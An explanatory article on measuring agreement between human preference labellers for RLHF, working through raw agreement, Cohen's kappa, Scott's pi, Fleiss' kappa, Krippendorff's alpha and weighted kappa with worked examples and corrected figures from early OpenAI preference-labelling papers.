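# Agreement between preference labellers: chance-corrected measures, skewed comparisons and pilot batches

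## What does agreement between preference labellers tell us?

Preference labelling means comparing two AI responses to the same prompt and recording which one is better. Developers use the records to train language models and to test one model against another. A person who makes these comparisons is a labeller, and a language model that makes them is a model judge. A preference pair is one prompt with its two responses. When two labellers judge the same pairs independently, their agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict. A high share is evidence that the verdicts do not depend much on who gave them. Researchers often report it as evidence of good data, which is a broader claim.

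### The labelling task

Most developers keep their labelling methods private. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. The largest recent public datasets come from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for one of them.

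Each labeller on that project saw a prompt, sometimes with an earlier conversation above it, and two responses from different language models. The labeller then chose one of six grades, which rated either response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or marked both responses as invalid. Labellers could not choose a tie, though other projects offer one, and the simplest projects ask only which response is better. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Three to five people judged each pair. More than 6,400 people took part, and the finished set contains 40,476 pairs.

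A rubric is the written instructions and criteria that labellers use to decide. Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first in theirs, then correctness, then clarity. Under this rubric, length and complexity of language should usually not directly affect the choice, but a labeller who considers two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.

In one of the rubric's worked cases, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. Response 2 gives the right date and city but wrongly names England. Labellers should prefer Response 1, even though it has two errors and Response 2 has one, because the user mainly asked who won. The case doesn't specify how strongly to prefer it, so two careful labellers could both prefer Response 1 and still choose different grades.

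### What the labels are for

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, labellers compare responses. Second, the developer combines the labels wherever several people judged the same responses. Third, the developer uses the resulting labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives a higher score to responses that labellers would like. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

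A simple formula links labels to scores. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this formula to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices more probable, so any regularity in those choices can end up in the scores, including one the developer never wanted.

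The same labels can also be used to test a finished model. Labellers compare its responses with another model's, and its win rate is the share of pairs in which they prefer its response. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, about 85% of the time.

### Why developers measure agreement

A program can check the final number in a maths problem against a known answer, but there is usually no such answer for a preference, such as which of two stories is more engaging. A developer can instead check whether a second person, given the same pair and rubric but not the first person's label, makes the same choice. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and consider it arguably the strongest kind of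 reliability and the most feasible to test. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a text-analysis program, gives the practical reason that trusted standards are rare, and where one exists for all the data there is little point in labelling the data again.

To measure agreement, a developer needs an overlap set, which consists of items that two or more labellers judge independently. It can be the whole dataset, as in the NVIDIA project, or a sample, if most pairs go to a single person. Hayes and Krippendorff require a random or nearly random sample and labellers of a kind that could be found elsewhere. Independence matters most. Labellers who discuss the rubric or settle doubtful cases by consensus will agree more often, but Krippendorff warns that their agreement no longer shows whether other people could reproduce the labels from the written instructions.

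Agreement is also the wrong target for some projects. Coyne argues that it suits labellers who stand in for the developer or report on matters of fact, since they can converge on the developer's judgement or the facts. Labellers who represent the views of a population should differ wherever the population differs.

### Raw agreement

Suppose that labellers A and B each judge ten pairs, with a plain choice between Response 1 and Response 2.

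| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Labeller B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Same label? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The two labellers give the same label on eight pairs out of ten, so their raw agreement is 0.8, or 80%. Each pair scores 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. Raw agreement, written p_o, is the mean of those scores. With only ten pairs, one different choice would change it by ten percentage points.

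Published figures for preference pairs often fall a little below this. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference labelling, found nearly 80% agreement between people on a random sample of 300 pairs.

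Agreement rates between labellers help in judging a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their labellers at a time. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. The labellers matched each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models' accuracy looks much better than it would against a ceiling of 100%.

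### Agreement, self-consistency, accuracy and validity

A high p_o does not prove that the labels are correct or that each labeller is dependable. A developer has to check each of those properties separately.

| Property | The question | What a developer needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Do two labellers give the same verdict on the same pair? | An overlap set |
| Self-consistency | Does one labeller give the same verdict on the same pair later? | Repeated pairs, after a delay |
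| Accuracy | Does the verdict match a known answer? | Pairs with a trusted answer |
| Validity | Does the label capture what the developer wanted to know? | Evidence from outside the labels, such as the reasons labellers give |

Labellers repeat their own labels less often than most people would guess. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and to label them again two weeks later. On average, the workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The study was small and did not use preference pairs. It also deliberately chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so ordinary items would probably give higher figures. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between two people may be each person's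 own inconsistency, and the two can't be separated using an overlap set alone.

Labellers can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one, though this is a lenient test on so short a scale. But agreement between labellers on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

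Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and a developer can usually write one for a few pairs. The Euro 2024 pair would work, because the rubric settles which response should win. The similarity study used pairs of identical responses for the same purpose. Such pairs catch labellers who are not reading, but they are much less informative about accuracy on hard pairs, where a developer most needs human judgement.

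Validity is the hardest of the four to check, because a labeller can pass the other three tests and still be answering a different question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeller takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. A labeller who always reads it as "informative" will be self-consistent, and two labellers who share that reading will tend to agree. But if the developer wanted responses that comfort people in distress, their labels reliably record a different quality. Model judges have a similar weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them and found that high consistency on repeated runs often hid a severe position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

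If every pair has one right answer and labellers make a two-way choice, exactly one of A and B is right whenever they disagree. In the ten-pair example they disagree twice, which gives two right labels and two wrong ones. On the other eight pairs, both could be right every time, for 18 right labels out of 20, or both could be wrong every time, for 2 out of 20. Their average accuracy is therefore between 10% and 90%. Agreement is worth measuring because low agreement limits how high average accuracy can be. Higher agreement widens the possible range in both directions, and at 100% agreement average accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

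### Perfect agreement on a worthless label

Suppose two labellers, tired or paid by the pair, always choose the longer response, without conferring. On any overlap set in which the two responses in each pair differ in length, their raw agreement is 100%. If they label the same pairs again a month later, their self-consistency is also 100%, since the lengths have not changed. If the longer response is better in half the pairs, their accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Their labels record only which response is longer, so a reward model trained on them will learn to score length.

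Labellers who work separately still share the pair they are comparing, the rubric and any habits they all brought with them. Agreement shows that some mixture of these produced the verdicts, but not which one. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) makes the same point about witnesses, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Real labellers are far less extreme than this. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of preference data, found that the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer responses in the data. The NVIDIA rubric pushes labellers the other way. If two people consider a pair tied and follow the rubric's rule for ties, they will both choose the shorter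 response and count as agreeing, although neither saw any difference in quality.

Labellers can agree through a shared habit or by chance, without judging quality. Chance agreement raises the published figures for raw agreement quoted above. Two labellers who toss coins to choose between Response 1 and Response 2 will agree on about half the pairs, so InstructGPT's 72.6% should be compared with roughly 50% rather than zero. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for this chance agreement.

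The level of agreement expected by chance also depends on how many labels there are and how often each is chosen. If the coin-tossers had a tie option and picked evenly among the three labels, they would agree on only a third of the pairs. If they had two labels and each chose Response 1 nine times in ten without reading anything, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), which is more than any of the groups of people above achieved by reading the responses.

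## How is agreement between two labellers corrected for chance?

A chance-corrected coefficient measures how far two labellers' agreement is from the chance level towards perfect agreement. To calculate one, a developer estimates chance agreement, p_e, which is how often the two would agree if they labelled without regard to the responses. The developer then rescales raw agreement, p_o, so that the chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1. The best-known coefficients share this rescaling but estimate p_e differently, so the same labels can produce different corrected values.

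### The common formula

In the earlier ten-pair example, labellers A and B each chose Response 1 five times, so chance agreement is 0.5. Their raw agreement of 0.8 is 0.3 above that level. Raw agreement can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gap is 0.5. Their chance-corrected agreement is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6.

The same steps work for any p_o and p_e:

corrected agreement = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

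The division matters because the room for improvement over chance varies between tasks. Suppose two pairs of labellers both reach 91% raw agreement. In the first pair, each labeller chooses each response half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and the corrected value is 0.82. In the second pair, each labeller chooses Response 1 nine times in ten, so chance agreement is the 82% calculated earlier. Their raw agreement is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a corrected value of 0.5.

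A value of 0 can occur even when raw agreement is high, if chance agreement is equally high. Negative values mean the labellers agreed less often than the model of chance predicts. In a small overlap set, a value slightly below 0 may be noise, but a strongly negative one suggests a systematic cause, such as one labeller reading the scale backwards.

If the labellers never agree, p_o is 0 and the formula gives −p_e/(1 − p_e). *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, explains that this lowest value is not always −1. It is −1 only when p_e is 0.5. Artstein and Poesio point out that the corrected value is always below raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, because chance always accounts for some of the agreement.

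### Cohen's kappa, step by step

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa, written κ, in 1960. Suppose that labellers A and B now judge 100 preference pairs, with these results:

| | B chose Response 1 | B chose Response 2 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose Response 1 | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| A chose Response 2 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total for B | 60 | 40 | 100 |

1. Raw agreement comes from the two cells in which the labels match. 55 + 15 = 70, so p_o = 0.70.
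2. The totals give each labeller's label shares, which are how often that labeller used each label. A chose Response 1 in 80% of pairs and B in 60%.
3. If the two chose independently, both would choose Response 1 in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of pairs and both would choose Response 2 in 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Adding these gives p_e = 0.56.
4. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32.

The multiplication in the third step models chance. B chose Response 1 in 60 pairs. If A's choices had nothing to do with the responses, A would still choose Response 1 in 80% of those pairs, and the two would match on 48. They actually matched on 55. They also matched on 15 pairs for Response 2, compared with 8 expected by chance. Each surplus is 7 pairs, and together they make up the 14 points of agreement above chance.

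### Three models of chance

Two older coefficients use the same formula but calculate p_e differently. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed S in 1954, and William Scott proposed pi, written π, in 1955. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986), a report from the testing organisation ETS, explains that all three coefficients assume two labellers choosing by chance would do so independently. The coefficients differ in how often they assume each label would be chosen by chance.

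- **S** makes every label equally likely. With k labels, p_e is 1/k, whatever the labellers did.
- **Scott's pi** gives both labellers the same shares, which come from pooling their labels. A and B chose Response 1 in 140 of their 200 judgements, so the shared figure is 70%.
- **Cohen's kappa** keeps each labeller's own shares, 80% for A and 60% for B.

For a two-way choice, Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, give compact formulas for the last two. If p₁ and p₂ are the labellers' shares of Response 1, and p is their average, then p_e is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for kappa and p² + (1 − p)² for pi. The table of 100 pairs gives three different answers:

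| Coefficient | Shares of Response 1 under chance | p_e | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% for both | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | 70% for both | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa | 80% for A, 60% for B | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Pi is never higher than S or kappa on the same data. It equals S when the pooled labels are evenly split, and it equals kappa when both labellers use each label at the same rate. Kappa can be above or below S. In Artstein and Poesio's example, which also has 70% raw agreement, S is 0.40, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348. The choice between pi and kappa can therefore matter much less than the choice between S and either of them.

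The usual complaint about S, which Scott himself made, is that adding labels can inflate it. Suppose the developer had offered A and B a tie option and neither had used it. The labels in the table would be the same, but p_e would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and S would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. Pi and kappa would not change, because an unused label has a share of zero. Artstein and Poesio add that a developer who knows nothing about the label shares in advance can still estimate them from the labels afterwards.

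Equal shares are easier to defend for preference pairs than for most labelling tasks. If the developer randomises which response appears first, careful labellers should choose each position about half the time in the long run. This is a reason to set p_e at 0.5 before labelling begins. It also suggests that A's 80 choices of Response 1 probably reflect a habit of favouring the first response, and S leaves that habit out of its estimate of chance.

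"Kappa" can refer to more than one measure. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, describe a version that assumes both labellers use each label at the same rate and is equivalent to Scott's index. Artstein and Poesio describe a similar confusion in computational linguistics, where for years "kappa" usually meant an extension of Scott's pi to more than two labellers. If a report gives a kappa without a formula, readers can't be sure which model of chance it uses.

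### Why kappa can rise when labellers diverge

Many people find it odd that kappa can change when A and B still agree on the same 70 pairs, 55 for Response 1 and 15 for Response 2, and only the direction of their 30 disagreements changes.

| A chose 1, B chose 2 | A chose 2, B chose 1 | A's share of Response 1 | B's share of Response 1 | Scott's pi | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 70% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
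| 25 | 5 | 80% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0 | 85% | 55% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Raw agreement is 70% in every row, but kappa rises as the labellers' shares move apart. Labellers with different shares would agree less often by chance, so p_e falls from 0.58 to 0.56 and then to 0.535, and raw agreement exceeds it by more. With two labels, kappa's p_e is lower than pi's by half the square of the difference between the labellers' shares. A difference of 20 percentage points lowers it by 0.02, and 30 points by 0.045.

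The effect is largest when agreement is low. Suppose A chooses Response 1 in 90 pairs out of 100 and B makes the opposite choice every time. Both S and pi are then −1, but kappa is only −0.22, because labellers with such different shares would agree on 18% of pairs by chance.

Critics cited by Artstein and Poesio call it a paradox that a measure of agreement can rise as labellers become less alike. This matters for preference data because, if A's extra choices of Response 1 come from favouring whichever response appears first, the developer would want that habit to lower the coefficient, or at least not raise it.

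Artstein and Poesio think the paradox is weaker than it sounds, because p_o and p_e come from the same labels and usually change together. The example above artificially holds raw agreement at 70%. Labellers who both choose Response 1 in 70% of pairs could agree on all 100 pairs. If one chooses it in 85% and the other in 55%, they can agree on 70 at most, so the two labellers in the last row agree as often as their shares allow. Raw agreement usually falls when labellers' shares diverge, and kappa offsets part of that fall.

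Kappa suits a developer who wants to know how far to trust the verdicts that two particular people share, while pi suits one who wants to know whether other people using the same rubric would reproduce the labels. Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two will often disagree, so their advice is hard to reproduce, but when both recommend the same purchase, the investor has better reason to trust it than if two optimists had recommended it. Similarly, if one labeller leans towards long responses and another towards short ones, a verdict they share is less likely to be based on length.

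Preference projects usually need the second kind of information. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), most comparisons went to a single labeller, and about 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. When a small overlap set is used to estimate the reliability of all the labels, Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or the closely related Krippendorff's alpha.

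Other statisticians disagree about what to do when label shares differ. Artstein and Poesio report that Zwick suggested first testing whether the labellers' shares differ significantly and, if they do, discarding the labels as unreliable, while Hsu and Field considered kappa the only legitimate index in that situation. Artstein and Poesio reject both views because pi works even when the shares differ. They also think the dispute has little practical importance, because the gap between pi and kappa narrows as agreement rises. They needed a lot of trial and error to construct an example in which only one of the two measures exceeded 0.80, a common cut-off.

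The simplest way round the problem is to publish the table of counts. Readers can then calculate all three coefficients from its four cells and see whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction, which none of the coefficients shows by itself.

### A shortcut for evenly balanced choices

When p_e is 0.5, the formula becomes very simple:

κ = (p_o − 0.5)/0.5 = 2p_o − 1

When chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, so raw agreement (p_o) of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. S always equals 2p_o − 1 for a two-way choice, because its p_e is 0.5 by definition. Pi equals 2p_o − 1 when the pooled labels are evenly split, and kappa does when at least one labeller's labels are evenly split. For example, if B chooses by tossing a coin, A will match B half the time even if A always chooses Response 1, so p_e is 0.5.

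The shortcut also means that kappa in these cases is the share of pairs on which the labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. At 75% agreement, kappa is 75% minus 25%, or 0.5. Two labellers would also average 75% agreement if they both recognised the better response in half the pairs and each tossed a coin for the rest. This example helps to explain why 75% is less impressive than it looks, although a kappa of 0.5 doesn't show that the labellers behaved this way.

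One percentage point of raw agreement corresponds to 0.02 on this scale, so margins of error double. Raw agreement of 73%, give or take 4 points, becomes 0.46, give or take 0.08.

With k equally likely labels, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 1/k, and chance-corrected agreement is (k × p_o − 1)/(k − 1), where p_o is the raw agreement. For a choice among four responses, p_e is 0.25, so 46% raw agreement becomes (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28.

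### Early published figures, corrected

Three early OpenAI projects published raw agreement for people comparing text from language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labellers chose the best of four texts, such as the most positive continuation of a book passage or the best summary of a Reddit post. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare Reddit summaries two at a time. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for InstructGPT across a much broader range of requests.

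The last column below corrects each figure with S, so it assumes that every available choice was equally likely by chance.

| Project | People compared | Choice | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers, positive continuations | Best of 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers, summaries | Best of 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Author and labeller, positive continuations | Best of 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
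| Ziegler and colleagues | Author and labeller, summaries | Best of 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors, both tasks | Best of 4 | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | Better of 2 | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeller and researcher | Better of 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Better of 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
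| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who produced training data | Pairs | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers from a separate group | Pairs | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The 2019 paper contradicts itself about two of these figures. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers. Its appendix gives them as the agreement between labellers, and gives 44% and 38% as the agreement between an author and a labeller. The appendix is probably right, because it describes the calculation and gives a margin of error for each figure. On either reading, the corrected values are below 0.3 for every pair that includes a labeller.

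Researchers agreed with each other on about 61% of choices in the 2019 project and 73% in the 2020 project, but the corrected values are nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.46, and the margins of error are several times larger than the difference. The 2019 researchers chose among four texts instead of two, which gave them many more ways to disagree. Labellers agreed with each other much more in the later project even after correction, at about 0.45 compared with 0.17–0.28 in the earlier one.

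Stiennon and colleagues had changed their methods to improve agreement. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers on shared examples, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the lowest performers. These changes may partly explain the better figures, but the summaries also came from different models and the labellers faced a different choice. Picking the best of four can be harder than picking the better of two, and correcting for the number of options does not remove that difference in difficulty. Even within the 2020 project, raw agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, or 0.30 to 0.70 after correction for chance.

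#### What the conversions assume

Equal chances are a reasonable assumption for some of these figures. Agreement in the 2019 paper was checked on sets in which one model had written all four texts, so no position had a built-in advantage. The 77% and 73% figures that involve researchers in the 2020 paper likewise come from pairs in which both summaries came from the same model. Labellers may still have favoured one position, but a mild preference would barely change the corrected figure. If both people chose the first response 60% of the time, p_e would be 0.52, and a raw figure of 73% would correct to 0.44 instead of 0.46.

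A strong preference for one label would matter far more. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* discusses a panel whose members rated cases as "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Their published agreement ranged from 60% to 82.5%, but the share of cases given each label was not published. If each member used both labels equally, 60% agreement would give a chance-corrected value of 0.20. If each member called 80% of cases appropriate, chance agreement would be 68% and the corrected value would be −0.25.

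Leaving out ties can also raise measured agreement. Labellers in the 2020 project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either the labeller or the researcher was indifferent. Chance agreement on the rest is 50%, as they state, but the pairs they removed were probably among the hardest. The 77% agreement would probably have been lower if everyone had been forced to choose.

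The labels must also be independent, which no coefficient can test. Stiennon and colleagues let labellers discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. Their own researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Correcting for chance turns 95% into 0.90, but that figure mainly measures how well the researchers could settle their differences.

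The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses at once, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Two random rankings without ties put any given pair in the same order half the time, so 50% is still the right chance level. But a labeller who ranks response X above Y and Y above Z has also ranked X above Z, without making a separate judgement. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking therefore carry less information about agreement than 36 pairs judged one at a time, and a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

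## How is agreement measured with many labellers, ties and degrees of preference?

Cohen's kappa applies to two labellers who judged the same items, and it counts every mismatch as equally serious. It often doesn't suit preference projects, where hundreds of people may each judge a few shared pairs and may be able to mark a tie or rate the strength of their preference. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend chance correction to any number of labellers. Alpha and weighted kappa also let a developer count some disagreements as more serious than others. How the developer treats ties often matters more than which of these coefficients they choose, and can change the result from 0.44 to 0.72 on the same labels.

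### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss extended kappa to items that each have the same number of labels in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). Different people can label different items.

With three labellers, an item can be partly agreed: two people choose response A and the third calls a tie. Fleiss' kappa therefore uses the share of matches among all the ways of setting one label beside another. Three labels allow three such matches, and in this case only one of them succeeds, so agreement on the item is 1/3. In general, if n people label an item and n_j of them choose label j, then

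agreement on the item = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For Fleiss' kappa, raw agreement, p_o, is the share of labeller pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement, p_e, comes from pooling everyone's labels, squaring each label's share and adding the squares. The usual formula then gives the coefficient. Despite its name, Artstein and Poesio class Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Scott's pi, because it pools the labels.

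Suppose that a project has collected these labels on seven preference pairs:

| Preference pair | A better | Tie | B better | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none possible |

Fleiss' kappa works for the first five comparisons, which have three labels each. Their average agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 + 0)/5 = 0.533. Of their 15 labels, 7 are for A, 2 are ties and 6 are for B, so p_e is (7/15)² + (2/15)² + (6/15)² = 0.396. Fleiss' kappa is (0.533 − 0.396)/(1 − 0.396), or about 0.23.

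### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation in steps. Observed disagreement, D_o, is the average distance between two labels on the same item. Expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole overlap set, regardless of item. Alpha is 0 when the two averages are equal, meaning that labels on the same item are, on average, no closer together than labels drawn at random.

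The developer chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. With unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. With labels on a numerical scale, it is the square of the difference, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

Alpha can handle missing labels. An item counts in proportion to the number of labels it received, and an item with a single label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. In the table above, alpha can include pair 6 but not pair 7, which leaves 17 labels. If every mismatch has a distance of 1, D_o is 0.412, D_e is 0.632 and alpha is 0.35.

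Alpha also differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa on complete data because it corrects for small samples. On the first five pairs alone, alpha is 0.28 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.23. When all mismatches count equally, the gap is (1 − Fleiss' kappa) divided by the total number of labels. With 15 labels the gap is 0.05, and with 1,000 it would be less than 0.001.

The choice of distance has a larger effect. If the three labels are placed one step apart on a scale, with the tie in the middle, alpha for the six usable pairs rises from 0.35 to 0.50. In Krippendorff's example, four people label 12 items on a five-point scale, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five points are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Most of the disagreements are between neighbouring points, so alpha rises when small disagreements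 count for less than large ones.

The version for ranks might suit preference grades, because nobody can be sure that "slightly better" and "better" are as far apart as "better" and "much better". It measures the distance between two grades by counting the labels that fall between them plus half of the labels in each of the two grades, so a grade that nobody used adds no distance.

### When hundreds of people each label a few items

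Alpha is the better default for a large project, because the number of labels per item usually varies. In the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, three to five people judged each pair. To use Fleiss' kappa, a developer would have to cut every pair to three labels, or calculate the coefficient separately for pairs with three, four and five labels. If every item in the overlap set has the same number of labels, and the labels have no order, either coefficient is suitable.

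Both coefficients pool everyone's labels, so neither shows who is causing the disagreement. A few prolific labellers can dominate the result, and one careless person among hundreds will barely change it.

Another common method is to calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of labellers and average the results. Artstein and Poesio consider this worse practice than using a coefficient designed for many labellers. If everyone labelled every item, the average raw agreement between pairs equals p_o in Fleiss' kappa, so the two methods differ in how they correct for chance. Cohen's kappa uses the two labellers' own label shares, so averaging applies a separate correction to each pair, and some of those corrections can be extreme.

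Averaging kappa across pairs of labellers causes serious problems when the labellers have few comparisons in common. Suppose two labellers share four comparisons. One chooses A every time and the other chooses A three times. They agree on 75% of the comparisons, but chance agreement is also 75%, so their kappa is 0. If both choose A all four times, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Software that skips undefined values would leave out two labellers who agreed perfectly. A plain average also gives two labellers who shared four comparisons as much weight as two who shared 400.

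In a big project, most pairs of labellers have no comparisons in common. With 6,400 labellers, more than 20 million pairs are possible. If five labellers judged each of 40,476 comparisons, at most about 2% of those pairs would have judged the same comparison.

The choice of coefficient matters much less when a small panel labels everything. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) had eight experts rate 12 geometry problems on 14 qualities. They compared Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Conger's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers and still calculates chance agreement from how often each person used each label. For one quality, how likely a problem was to give students a positive view of mathematics, the three coefficients ranged only from 0.17 to 0.20.

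### Weighted kappa

In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) adapted his kappa coefficient to give partial credit for small disagreements. The developer assigns a weight to every possible mismatch, with larger weights for worse disagreements. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. As in ordinary kappa, the disagreement expected by chance depends on how often each of the two labellers uses each label.

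Two sets of weights are common. If the ordered labels are numbered from 1 to k, the linear weight for labels a and b is |a − b|/(k − 1), and the quadratic weight is the square of that. With the three labels "A better", "tie" and "B better", the weights are:

| Disagreement | Ordinary kappa | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller calls a tie, the other prefers a response | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
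| The labellers prefer opposite responses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linear weights count one reversed preference as heavily as two disagreements in which only one labeller chose a tie. Quadratic weights count it as heavily as four. The developer chooses the ratio by judging which errors do more harm, not by deriving it from the data, so a published weighted kappa for preference data means little without its weights.

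On longer scales, the standard weights can treat a disagreement about which response is better the same as a disagreement about how much better it is. NVIDIA's six grades have no tie in the middle, so the two "slightly better" grades are neighbours. If one labeller slightly prefers Response 1 and another slightly prefers Response 2, the quadratic weight is (1/5)², or 0.04. The weight is also 0.04 when two labellers prefer the same response but one grades it "better" and the other "much better".

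A developer who will train only on the direction of each preference should care far more about the first dispute. The developer can merge the grades into two labels and report an ordinary kappa for direction beside the weighted one for strength, or set the weights by hand, since Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen placed no general constraints on them. Either way, fixing the weights before looking at the labels is safer, because it is easy to find weights that raise the weighted kappa.

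Weights also assume that the labels have a meaningful order. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts to grade 30 answers from an AI assistant for chemists. For one criterion, whether the assistant kept to its intended scope, the labels were "below target", "on target" and "above target". Granqvist and colleagues warn that a kappa with ordered weights isn't strictly appropriate here, because the two outer labels describe opposite failures. NVIDIA's option to mark both responses as invalid raises a similar problem, because it has no place on a scale of preference. Treating it as a missing label allows alpha to be calculated, but hides any disagreement about which pairs are invalid. The developer should measure that disagreement separately.

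Granqvist and colleagues also report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for their experts and an average weighted kappa of 0.59 across all pairs of experts. The second figure involves both averaging and partial credit, so the difference of 0.05 can't be attributed to either one alone.

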